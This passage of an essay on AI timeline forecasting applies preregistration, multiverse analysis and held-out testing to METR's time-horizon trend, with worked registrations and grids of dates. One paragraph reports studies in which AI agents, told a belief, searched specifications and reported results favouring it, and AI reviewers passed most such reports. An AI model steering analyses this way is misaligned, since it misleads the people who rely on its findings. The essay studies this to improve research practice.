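Only 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The rest came from the same people reconsidering how to model the problem. The shift is only three and a quarter years when compared against the old model's exponential run.

The authors' own forecasts moved less. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 for a superhuman coder to late 2029 for the somewhat easier automated coder, and Lifland's went from 2030 to mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that news reports on the change contained substantial errors.

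Then the dates moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had returned to 2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods using programmers' speed-up and revenue because they saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. They weren't sure which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By then, the earliest of the three forecasters' medians was November 2027.

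The new model kept the old one's most sensitive parameter in a new form, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A value of 1 gives exponential growth against effective compute, and 0.9 makes each doubling 10% easier than the last. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, pointed out in January 2026 that there is little data to set this factor and that it can by itself move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050. Horizons have grown a lot since then, so fewer doublings remain and the range should now be narrower.

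In a similar check, Kokotajlo had replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one, which delayed his forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential doubled every four months, as it seemed to for recent models, the date was 2030.

A complicated model can hide how much depends on one such number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, partly for this reason.

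### What the second method added

Method 2 did provide a check on the superexponential curve. Its time-horizon step runs from about three hours to about 90 hours, which takes five doublings, compared with Lifland's 16 in Method 1. At the median doubling time of three months, five doublings take 15 months on an exponential curve and 12 on a superexponential one. In Method 1, the choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years. Method 2 therefore depends much less on which curve is used, although the forecasters had shortened its doubling time partly because growth might be superexponential.

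It also considered skills that METR's tasks hardly test, such as working from vague instructions. Nobody had data on how long AI would take to acquire these skills, so the forecasters had to guess. Their guesses affected the forecasts more than the choice of method did. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 16 months apart and both of Jurkovic's fell in 2027, but FutureSearch used Method 2 and got 2032. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* moves the date to 2033 after allowing for government intervention and setbacks at AI companies.

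The shared peak around 2027 is even weaker evidence. When titotal removed AI's research speed-ups from Lifland's version of Method 2, the median moved four years later but the most likely year stayed the same. Because the peak didn't move after such a large change, it is little evidence that the assumptions behind it are right.

The two methods together provided little more evidence than a single forecast would have. The second method gave a reader who had already seen Lifland's Method 1 a reason to expect a somewhat later date, rather than more confidence in 2027.

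## What would preregistration demand of a timeline forecast?

Readers can't check whether an analyst tuned a forecast's parameters, as Lifland thinks he probably did for *AI 2027*. Preregistration gives them a dated plan they can check. A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, keeps a copy that the researcher can't alter. Readers can then distinguish confirmatory analysis, which tests a prediction as the plan specified, from exploratory analysis, in which the data help suggest the method or the conclusion.

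In a registered report, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. This stops researchers and editors from suppressing unwelcome findings.

### Effects in psychology and medicine

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Of the ordinary articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a similar drop in large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard for them, 17 found a significant benefit, while only 2 of the 25 later trials did.

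Neither comparison is an experiment. Psychologists often choose registered reports for replications of doubtful findings, and heart medicine changed in other ways around 2000. But the differences are large and in the direction we would expect from flexible analysis and selective publication.

Preregistration without a reviewer seems to do less. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower.

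One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans without telling anyone. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. In medicine, Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered outcomes and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, each trial report included about five added outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

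So a timeline forecast probably needs an outside reader to check that the plan is specific and later compare it with what the forecaster did. It also needs a commitment to publish the comparison. Forecasters rarely have trouble publishing a date, but when one fails, they can publish the next without mentioning it.

### Nobody is blind to the trend

On the Open Science Framework's standard form, researchers report how much they already know, with options ranging from registering before the data exist to registering after analysing them. For AI progress up to today, every forecaster is close to the second case. Even someone who has never fitted a line to METR's chart knows roughly which line would fit, because the chart is so familiar. ErnestScribbler introduces it to readers with the words "You've all seen it."

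Psychologists who reuse old survey data have the same difficulty. Guides by Weston and colleagues (2019) and van den Akker and colleagues (2021) advise them to list what they already know about the data, including others' published results. The list helps readers judge how much that knowledge could have shaped the plan, but the analyst is still not blind to the data.

The better option is to register an analysis of data that don't exist yet. The economist David Neumark did this for the American minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997. He committed to a detailed set of statistical tests before he could see the employment figures, and published the results in 2001. He knew past minimum wage studies as well as AI forecasters know METR's chart, so those studies could influence his choice of tests, but he couldn't adjust the tests to fit the new figures.

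A timeline forecaster can do the same with models that companies have not yet released. But METR tests some models before they are public, and notes that there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. A forecaster who works at METR or at an AI company should therefore declare any unpublished results they have seen.

### What METR's own checks can confirm

METR's original paper shows where preregistration would separate exploratory from confirmatory work. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with other curves, task weightings and groups of human testers, and with estimated training dates in place of release dates, and found the results largely robust. They also disclose that these checks informed their choice of method, and that they ran them on a slightly different version of the data and filtering.

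METR's scoring, for example, counts each attempt as a success or a failure. When the team gave partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon came out at nearly two hours, about twice the published figure. The team thought partial credit captured more information from the longest tasks but overstated recent models' abilities, so it kept the stricter rule. That reason is sensible, but the team gave it after seeing the results under both rules.

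Preregistration would require the team to label the scoring rule, the weighting, the exponential curve and the decision to extend the series back to 2019 as exploratory. The label isn't a criticism, since researchers have to explore before they have a method to register. But the robustness checks helped to choose the method, so they can't count as an independent test of it. To run such a test, the team would have had to fix the 207-day doubling time and then apply it to models released afterwards.

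The paper also gives two different ranges for the same milestone, so there is no single prediction to test. Its introduction puts the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the milestone arrives in early 2031, it will fall within the first range but outside the second.

### A model registration

A registration in December 2026 could look like the one below. For illustration, I assume that the fit in item 7 gave a horizon of 40 hours (the reported work week) on 20 November 2026 and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

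1. Prior knowledge: the analyst has seen everything METR published up to 20 November 2026, and nothing unpublished.
2. Task suite: METR's November 2026 version. If METR replaces it, the analyst converts the new scores using the median ratio among models that METR has scored on both versions, and needs at least five such models.
3. Frontier model: the publicly released model with the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the checkpoint, using the index's November 2026 method.
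4. Missing measurements: METR has 90 days after each checkpoint to publish. If it hasn't measured the frontier model by then, the highest horizon it has published counts as a lower bound.
5. Saturated measurements: if METR calls readings above some length unreliable, a reading above that length counts only as "at least" that length.
6. Success curve: METR's standard logistic curve at 50% success, with a separate steepness for each model. The analyst also reports the result with one shared steepness, but it doesn't affect the verdict.
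7. Window and functional form: a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons of frontier models released from January 2024 to 20 November 2026. The analyst doesn't refit it before the last checkpoint.
8. Finish line: 167 working hours.
9. Prediction: the values in the table below, with an arrival date in early July 2027 (80% interval late March to early November 2027).
10. Failure: the forecast fails if METR's point estimate for the frontier model on 31 December 2027 lies outside the 80% interval. A lower bound counts as a failure only if it is above the top of the interval. If it is below the bottom, there is no verdict.

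Several of these rules fix a choice that forecasters could otherwise make after seeing the results. Item 3 uses Epoch AI's index to pick the model because choosing the one with the longest measured horizon would favour models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. Item 4 matters because missing estimates may not be random. In May 2026, METR had no horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes an estimate once it is confident in it, and confidence is hardest to reach for the strongest models.

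Item 10 uses the point estimate because METR's intervals are so wide that the forecast could hardly fail if any overlap with them counted as success.

The prediction interval combines two sources of error, measured in doublings:

standard error = √(0.7² + (0.6 × years ahead)²)

The 0.7 covers uncertainty about the starting level and how far a single model may fall from the trend, and the 0.6 covers uncertainty about the growth rate. Both values are judgements, and registering them stops the analyst from widening the interval later. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors on either side of the central forecast.

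| Checkpoint | Predicted horizon | 80% interval | If doubling takes 207 days | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 163 hours | 81–328 hours | 84 hours | 177 hours |
| 31 December 2027 | 522 hours | 221–1,231 hours | 156 hours | 840 hours |

The last two columns show what the test could detect. In June, even METR's old long-run rate would give a result inside the interval, so a success then would provide little evidence about the rate. By December, the old rate would give a result outside the interval, which is why item 10 uses that date. A superexponential curve stays well inside at both checkpoints. This registration could therefore provide evidence against a slow trend, but it couldn't establish whether the trend is exponential or superexponential, and the forecaster shouldn't later cite a success as evidence for an exponential.

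The December prediction is about three months of human work, which METR may be unable to measure reliably because of saturation. Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by registering the date at which models pass a lower level. Starting from 40 hours, the fast trend reaches 100 hours in mid-April 2027, and the 207-day trend reaches it in late August. A suite that is reliable up to just over 100 hours could distinguish the two trends.

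A lower bound can be enough to decide a question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* follows an earlier forecast by the same team, who predicted from data up to April 2026 that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is very imprecise, but even its lower end, 8 minutes, is above that.

### Corrections to the scoring code

METR's analysis code is public, so a registration can name the exact version. That version may turn out to contain a mistake, as in March 2026, when removing a penalty from the fit cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

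Suppose METR found an error of that size in the November scores. In the example, the starting horizon would fall from 40 hours to 32, and the December prediction, at the same doubling time, would fall from 522 hours to 417. If an analyst corrected the new scores but kept the old prediction, the forecast would look too high only because it still contained the error. A fair procedure would rerun every registered step on the corrected data, change nothing else, and publish the verdicts with and without the correction. If the verdicts disagree, the forecast is unresolved.

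People look for mistakes mainly when they dislike a result. A registration can limit this by accepting only corrections that METR applies to all models. It should also distinguish corrections, which make the code do what the plan describes, from improvements, which change the plan. For example, in the research note for METR (2026), Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours to limit the effect of overestimated times, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible difficulty curve is another improvement. Both are reasonable, but an analyst who adopts one after registering should report it as exploratory.

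It is not always clear whether a revision corrects a mistake or changes the method. METR regarded the penalty as a mistake, but if a forecaster had written it into a plan, removing it would have been a change of method. Publishing both verdicts is useful here too, because it doesn't require settling that question first.

### Forecasting questions, dated predictions and public code

Forecasters already use three practices that do part of the job.

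| Practice | Rule for judging the outcome | Analysis fixed in advance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting question | yes | no | yes |
| Dated public prediction | sometimes | rarely | yes |
| Version-controlled code | no | yes, if frozen before the new data | only if run forward |
| Registration | yes | yes | yes |

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, the question's author writes down what will count as a yes, and the site records each person's probabilities and when they gave them. The outcome is often defined more strictly than in a research paper. But forecasters can reach their probabilities however they like and change methods every week, so a good track record is evidence about the forecaster but only weak evidence about whether any particular curve predicts well.

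In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for more tournaments on intermediate milestones, because the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated anyone is. They also want decision-makers to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. For a forecasting question about that trigger to be resolvable, it would also have to specify the projects, the required success rate and the judge.

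Ajeya Cotra's prediction of 14 January 2026 is a good example of the second practice. Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and that the possibility of faster recent growth justified a higher estimate. Few forecasters disclose a judgement call so plainly. But METR changed its tasks in November, and the reported work-week horizon is almost exactly Cotra's 80th percentile. The task suite and rounding therefore determine whether the result falls inside the range, and a registration settles both beforehand.

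Cotra judged the prediction much too conservative as early as March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contained Cotra's whole range. Cotra acknowledged the noise and may well have been right to update. Preregistration would have kept the original forecast on the record, unchanged, alongside the new one.

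Public code, such as the full code ErnestScribbler published for the reanalysis of METR's trend, lets others repeat an analysis and see when it changed. But a repository doesn't record what the analyst tried before the first upload, and its owner can rewrite the history. AI widens this gap. ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all the code, and an analyst with that kind of help can try a hundred specifications in the time one used to take.

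### Few data points, rigid plans and bad models

One complaint is that so few frontier models appear each year that a registered test will rarely settle anything. Neumark had the same problem and warned that his limited data might not allow many significant findings. In the example above, if both forecasts have the same spread of errors, a December result exactly on the 207-day forecast would favour the slower rate by about 5 to 1. A June result exactly on that forecast would favour it by only 2 to 1. The analyst could not simply multiply these ratios, because an error in the starting level affects both checkpoints.

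A ratio of 5 to 1 is modest evidence, but it is enough to shift a forecaster who was undecided between the two rates. An unregistered analysis of the same models would provide no more evidence, and it would be easier to overlook how little there was.

A more practical worry is that the plan will be too rigid. METR has used three versions of its task suite in under two years, and a plan that assumed the first would now be useless. Conditional rules like items 2, 4 and 5 deal with the changes an analyst can foresee. For the rest, the analyst can file a dated amendment, ideally before the next results come out, that explains what changed and what was already known. The danger is adding so many conditions that no result can count against the forecast. The forecaster should therefore report when a checkpoint produces no verdict, and if that keeps happening, the forecast isn't testable.

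The most serious objection is that preregistration does nothing to repair weak theory, as Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They are right. Anyone could have registered the hyperbola that put a singularity in November 2025. Registration would have made the failure impossible to miss, but given nobody a better reason to believe the curve beforehand. A bad model can also pass a registered test by luck, particularly over two or three doublings, where most curves give similar predictions.

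Registration can even make a forecast seem more credible than it should. The Open Science Framework allows researchers to keep a registration private for up to four years, so a forecaster could register ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Forecasters should make their timeline registrations public from the first day and list all the others they have filed.

Sceptics can use the same form. Someone who expects a plateau would register the ceiling, the date by which growth should have slowed, and the measured horizon that would prove them wrong. If Ge and colleagues had registered the ceiling of their S-curve, METR's next few results would have tested it without argument over what the curve had predicted.

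## What would a multiverse analysis demand?

Preregistration guards a forecast against tuning, but a registered plan still contains only one specification. If the plan fixes a 207-day doubling time, readers don't learn what the forecast would have been with 131 days. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification and reports the spread of results.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the method on one of the menstrual-cycle studies that Gelman and Loken discuss, the one that compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. The original team had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days and women in relationships more so (p = 0.012). The reanalysis took five steps:

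1. List the choices and the reasonable options for each. There were five choices, including which days count as fertile and who counts as single. The original team's own papers had used five different definitions of fertile and infertile days.
2. Combine the options. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 versions of the data.
3. Remove combinations that contradict themselves, which left 120.
4. Run the same test on every version.
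5. Show all the results and look for the choices that drive them.

Only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result. In a second, larger study by the original team, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended largely on how one ambiguous answer about relationships, "dating or involved with only one partner", was classified. If women who chose it were counted as being in relationships, the effect mostly disappeared. A clearer question would have cut the first study's 120 versions to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse. Forecasters could do the same by timing more people on long tasks, since they face several of their choices only because they have so few timings.

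Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who measured how flexible analysis produces false positives, later developed a similar method called the specification curve. The analyst selects specifications that are justified, valid and not near-copies of each other, then plots all the estimates from smallest to largest. A panel below the plot marks which options produced each estimate. If one option's marks are all at the left end, that option pushes the estimate down.

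The last step is a joint test, in which the analyst can shuffle the data to destroy any real effect, rerun every specification, and count how often the shuffled curve is as extreme as the real one. This test doesn't carry over well to forecasting. Shuffling the models' release dates would test whether time horizons have grown at all, which nobody doubts, and wouldn't help predict when they will reach a month.

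### When many people analyse the same data

A grid contains only the options its builder thought of. To find out what other analysts would do, researchers can give many of them the same data. In the best-known example, 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

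Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted their analysis plans before running them, and the organisers promised them authorship regardless of their results. Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive, and the rest indistinguishable from zero. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data.

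The organisers then catalogued 107 choices that at least three teams had made. These choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained even after accounting for the researchers' expertise and beliefs. So the choices an analyst would think to list may not be the ones that most affect the estimates.

It is disputed whether the teams' beliefs affected their results. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reanalysed the experiment and found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post, argues that their analysis was faulty.

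### AI agents as analysts

Such experiments used to take years of volunteers' time. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran one with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading in one stock-market fund. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. The choice to count volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point.

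The spread of estimates hardly changed when the agents revised their work after written reviews by other AI agents, but it collapsed after they saw the five top-rated reports. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. The convergence was spurious because the estimates came together without any new data. Forecasters who all read the same few prominent forecasts may be converging in a similar way.

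Gao and Xiao then built a system that divides the work among agents. One lists the choices behind a published study, a second judges which options are valid before any estimate exists, a third runs the valid combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. For two of the ten, no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction. METR's data and code are public, so almost any forecaster should be able to afford a similar analysis of AI arrival dates.

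The same tools make it cheap to search for a preferred answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68 per analysis. Agents with opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a model to report. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of them.

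The evidence on whether beliefs alone change agents' results is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested agents on the immigration question and found that an anti-immigration prompt changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Bertran and colleagues ran almost 5,000 analyses, some on METR's trial of AI assistance for programmers. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but telling them to look for support had a large one. On the METR data, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between the most sceptical agents and those told to search hardest.

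A reviewer can't detect selection in a forecast by reading one well-argued specification. But a fixed list of options has gaps too. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses fell outside their list of choices.

### METR's partial multiverse

Kwa and colleagues already did part of a multiverse analysis in METR's original paper. Their sensitivity analysis changes one part of the forecast at a time, in 10,000 random variations, and recalculates the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon.

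| What they varied | How | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, runs and models | Random resampling | Chance in the sample |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of settings | Analysts' choices |
| Human task times | A random factor for each task | Measurement noise |
| Fitting window | 2024–2025 models only | An analyst's choice |

This analysis produced the paper's 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 2024–2025 trend alone put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, though the researchers had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

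The 10,000 variations make the calculation precise, but most of them repeat one specification on slightly different data. Only two rows of the table vary an analyst's decisions. The finish line, the 50% success rate, the exponential curve and the rule for averaging human times all stay fixed. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise those averages by about 25%, which would bring the date forward by two months at 207 days per doubling.

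The row for human times also covers only errors that are independent from task to task, and those mostly cancel out. According to the same note, a colleague worries that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has misjudged the long tasks as a group, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The regularisation settings all included the penalty that METR later removed as a mistake, and a multiverse analysis can't expose an error that all its specifications share.

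Kwa and colleagues also left out future changes in the trend and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work. They say these two account for most of their uncertainty, so the two-year interval describes the smaller part. A fuller multiverse could use other curve shapes to represent changes in the trend, and a range of factors by which horizons shrink on real work.

### Sixteen dates from one formula

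Even a small grid shows how the choices interact. The one below applies the arrival-date formula to four of METR's doubling times, which come from different fitting windows and task suites. It combines each doubling time with two starting points, o3 (110 minutes, April 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes, November 2025), and two targets, one month and one year of work.

| Doubling time | o3 to 167 hours | Opus 4.5 to 167 hours | o3 to 2,000 hours | Opus 4.5 to 2,000 hours |
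|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Dec 2028 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2031 | Oct 2030 |
| 172 days | May 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jan 2030 | Dec 2029 |
| 131 days | Aug 2027 | Sept 2027 | Nov 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| 90 days | Nov 2026 | Feb 2027 | Oct 2027 | Jan 2028 |

The dates span just over four years. Of the eight dates for a one-month horizon, only the two that use 207 days fall inside Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval, and the other six fall before it.

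The doubling time affects the date most. Shortening it from 207 days to 90 brings the date forward by 20 to 39 months, depending on the other choices. Changing the finish line moves the date by 11 to 24 months. The doubling time alone accounts for 58% of the variance among the 16 dates, and the finish line for 38%. Nearly all the rest comes from the interaction between the two, since a more distant finish line matters more when growth is slow.

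The choice of starting point never moves the date by much more than three months, and the direction of the shift depends on the assumed doubling time. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 159 days. If an analyst assumes slower growth than that, Opus 4.5 is ahead of the assumed trend, so starting from it gives an earlier date than starting from o3. Assuming faster growth reverses the order.

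This ranking depends on the options in the grid. If a 125-year finish line replaced the one-year finish line, then on average changing the finish line would move the date by 4.3 years and changing the doubling time would move it by 3.6 years.

Adding curve shapes would widen the range far more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 16 dates run from July 2026 to April 2029, and the specification that gave the latest date in the table, January 2031, now gives the end of 2028. If growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling below 167 hours, the result is "never" in all 16 cells. The grid would then have 48 specifications and no average date, and curve shape would matter more than any other choice.

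### Which specifications belong in the grid?

A larger grid of specifications can hide a real effect if many of them are unjustified. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated a study of inflammation and depression with a true effect of 0.20. They then combined every predictor, control variable and outlier rule that a researcher might mechanically include. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, so a researcher who trusted it would have concluded that there was no effect. Many specifications used poor measures of inflammation, or controlled for fatigue, which in the simulation was partly a result of depression and so distorted the estimate. Del Giudice and Gangestad could justify only 12 of the specifications.

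They sort choices by what the analyst knows about the options:

- Equivalent options should give the same answer apart from chance. They belong in one multiverse.
- With non-equivalent options, one is better than another, or they answer different questions. They should not share a multiverse.
- With uncertain options, the analyst suspects a real difference but can't tell which is better. The analyst should explore them separately.

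By this standard, the 16-date grid should be split in two, because one month and one year are different milestones. The 90-day doubling time rests on a few models from 2024 with very wide error bars, and the date it gave when counted from o3 has already passed. The 172-day figure comes from METR's older task suite, whereas the 131-day figure covers a similar period on a larger, corrected suite. There is a good case for dropping both the 90-day and 172-day figures.

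The two starting points are close to equivalent, but one pairing needs correcting. It combines Opus 4.5's 289 minutes from the old suite with the 131-day doubling time from the new suite, on which Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes. Using 320 minutes instead moves the date by less than three weeks.

That leaves a choice between the long-run doubling time of 207 days and the recent one of 131 days, and nobody knows whether the recent rate will last. For a one-month horizon, the remaining dates fall in August and September 2027 at the recent rate and between October and December 2028 at the long-run rate. The gap of a little over a year comes from that one question, which readers can consider for themselves.

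But pruning gives the analyst a new way to steer the result. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can still add or omit paths selectively, and proposes asking many people which options are reasonable. Gao and Xiao's rule, to judge validity before seeing any estimates, is harder to follow here because every forecaster knows that a shorter doubling time means an earlier date. It would help if someone who expects an early date and someone who expects a late one each proposed options, and if they published their reasons for every exclusion. Where they can't agree, they can publish two grids.

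### Why counting specifications doesn't give a probability

Eleven of the 16 dates, or 69%, fall before 2029. That share depends on what the analyst put in the grid and can change without any new evidence about AI, so it shouldn't be read as a 69% chance. Removing the 90-day doubling time lowers it to 7 of 12, or 58%. Adding the 129-day doubling time from Poleg's chart instead, which is almost the same estimate as 131 days, raises it to 15 of 20, or 75%.

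Counting specifications gives each one equal weight, which implicitly treats them as equally likely to be right. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a many-analysts study as a multiverse weighted instead by how often analysts make each choice. But a popular choice can be wrong, and forecasters may have copied it from one another.

Miao and colleagues' m-value avoids this confusion as long as readers remember what it measures, which is the chance that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many such analyses. In the immigration experiment, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution. If a forecast had an m-value of 0.02, few analysts would reach a forecast that extreme from the same data. That would be a good reason to ask how the forecaster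 arrived at it, but it wouldn't mean the forecast has a 2% chance of being right.

*The Comet Toolbox*, which presents software for multiverse analysis in brain imaging, distinguishes between summarising a multiverse's results and finding the choices that make them differ. The second is safer for AI arrival dates, because the ranking of choices by their effect on the results can stay the same even when analysts disagree about how to weight them.

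### Weighting by predictive performance

A reader who has to plan for a date may still want probabilities. One way to get them is to reward the specifications that predicted later data well:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the specification gave to the later result

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. METR's reported horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, in November 2026 is an example. The table gives the horizon predicted for 20 November under each doubling time. The calculation starts with equal weights, combines both starting points, and assumes prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of either one doubling or half a doubling.

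| Doubling time | Predicted from o3 | Predicted from Opus 4.5 | Weight, error of one doubling | Weight, error of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 13 hours | 16 hours | 15% | 2% |
| 172 days | 19 hours | 21 hours | 26% | 12% |
| 131 days | 40 hours | 33 hours | 42% | 80% |
| 90 days | 163 hours | 78 hours | 16% | 7% |

The 131-day rate does best with either assumed error, but its share nearly doubles with the smaller one, so the analyst should fix the error size before seeing the result. Starting the test from o3 also favours that rate, because METR estimated it partly from models released after o3. METR had changed its tasks by November, so one doubling is the more sensible error to assume.

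These weights make it harder to tilt a grid by adding options. Suppose a sceptic adds a 400-day doubling time. With equal weights, it would take up a fifth of the grid. With predictive weights and an error of one doubling, it gets about 2%, because it predicted a horizon of only five to nine hours. Near-copies remain a problem, since two versions of a good specification would each receive a large weight, but the analyst can split one starting weight between them.

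Predictive weights can't help choose the finish line, because it is a definition and not a prediction. They also can't separate curves that have hardly diverged yet. Starting from Opus 4.5 with a first doubling of 131 days, the exponential curve predicted a horizon of 33 hours for November 2026, and a curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last predicted 40 hours. With an error of one doubling, the two curves get almost the same weight, but the exponential reaches a one-year horizon in January 2029 and the other curve reaches it in January 2028.

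## What would held-out testing demand, and how have past extrapolations done?

A multiverse analysis can show which choices move a date, but only later data can show which of them forecast well. Held-out testing means judging a fitted model on data not used to fit it. Barry and Nguyen and Fithian held out some of METR's tasks and predicted whether AI models would pass them, which tests the estimates of those models' abilities. Testing a forecast requires holding out later AI models instead.

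The usual method is rolling-origin testing, or hindcasting:

1. Pick a past date and discard every model released after it.
2. Fit a trend, using a rule for the window and the curve that was fixed beforehand.
3. Forecast the next six months, year or two years, with intervals.
4. Record how far off the forecast was, in doublings, and whether the interval contained the result.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

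The rule in step 2 has to stay fixed, because an analyst who tries twenty rules and keeps the one with the best hindcasts has used the held-out data for fitting. The analyst also has to compare the scores with those of a simple baseline, such as a forecast that extends the long-run rate.

### The record for 53 other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each year, they averaged the five most recent annual changes in the logarithm of a technology's cost, assumed that this average would continue, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

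Their forecasts start from the latest value rather than from a line fitted through all the values. They found this more accurate on average, especially for forecasts a short time ahead. This suggests that a time-horizon forecast for next year should start from the newest model's score, unless that score is unusually noisy.

They also derived how large the errors should be:

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

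Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the fit, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. The τ in the last bracket comes from random yearly variation, which accumulates. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers more years than the data.

METR's original series, from 2019 to 2025, contains six yearly changes. Suppose the yearly gain in time horizon varies with a standard deviation of one doubling. The formula then gives these typical errors, in doublings:

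| Years ahead | 6 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

At 207 days per doubling, an error of 3.9 doublings moves the arrival date by 2.2 years. For a milestone four years away, the formula gives an 80% interval about four years wide, twice as wide as the one Kwa and colleagues published. If the yearly gain varies by only half a doubling, the two intervals are about equally wide.

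The true errors could well be larger. In Farmer and Lafond's data, years of fast improvement tended to follow one another, and the squared errors were about twice what this simple formula predicts. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their sample, and METR's time horizons have grown faster than sequencing costs fell.

A window that started in 2023 would have contained only two yearly changes by early 2025, and the formula needs more than three. An analyst could use quarterly changes instead, but new frontier models don't arrive evenly, and models released close together share much of their technology.

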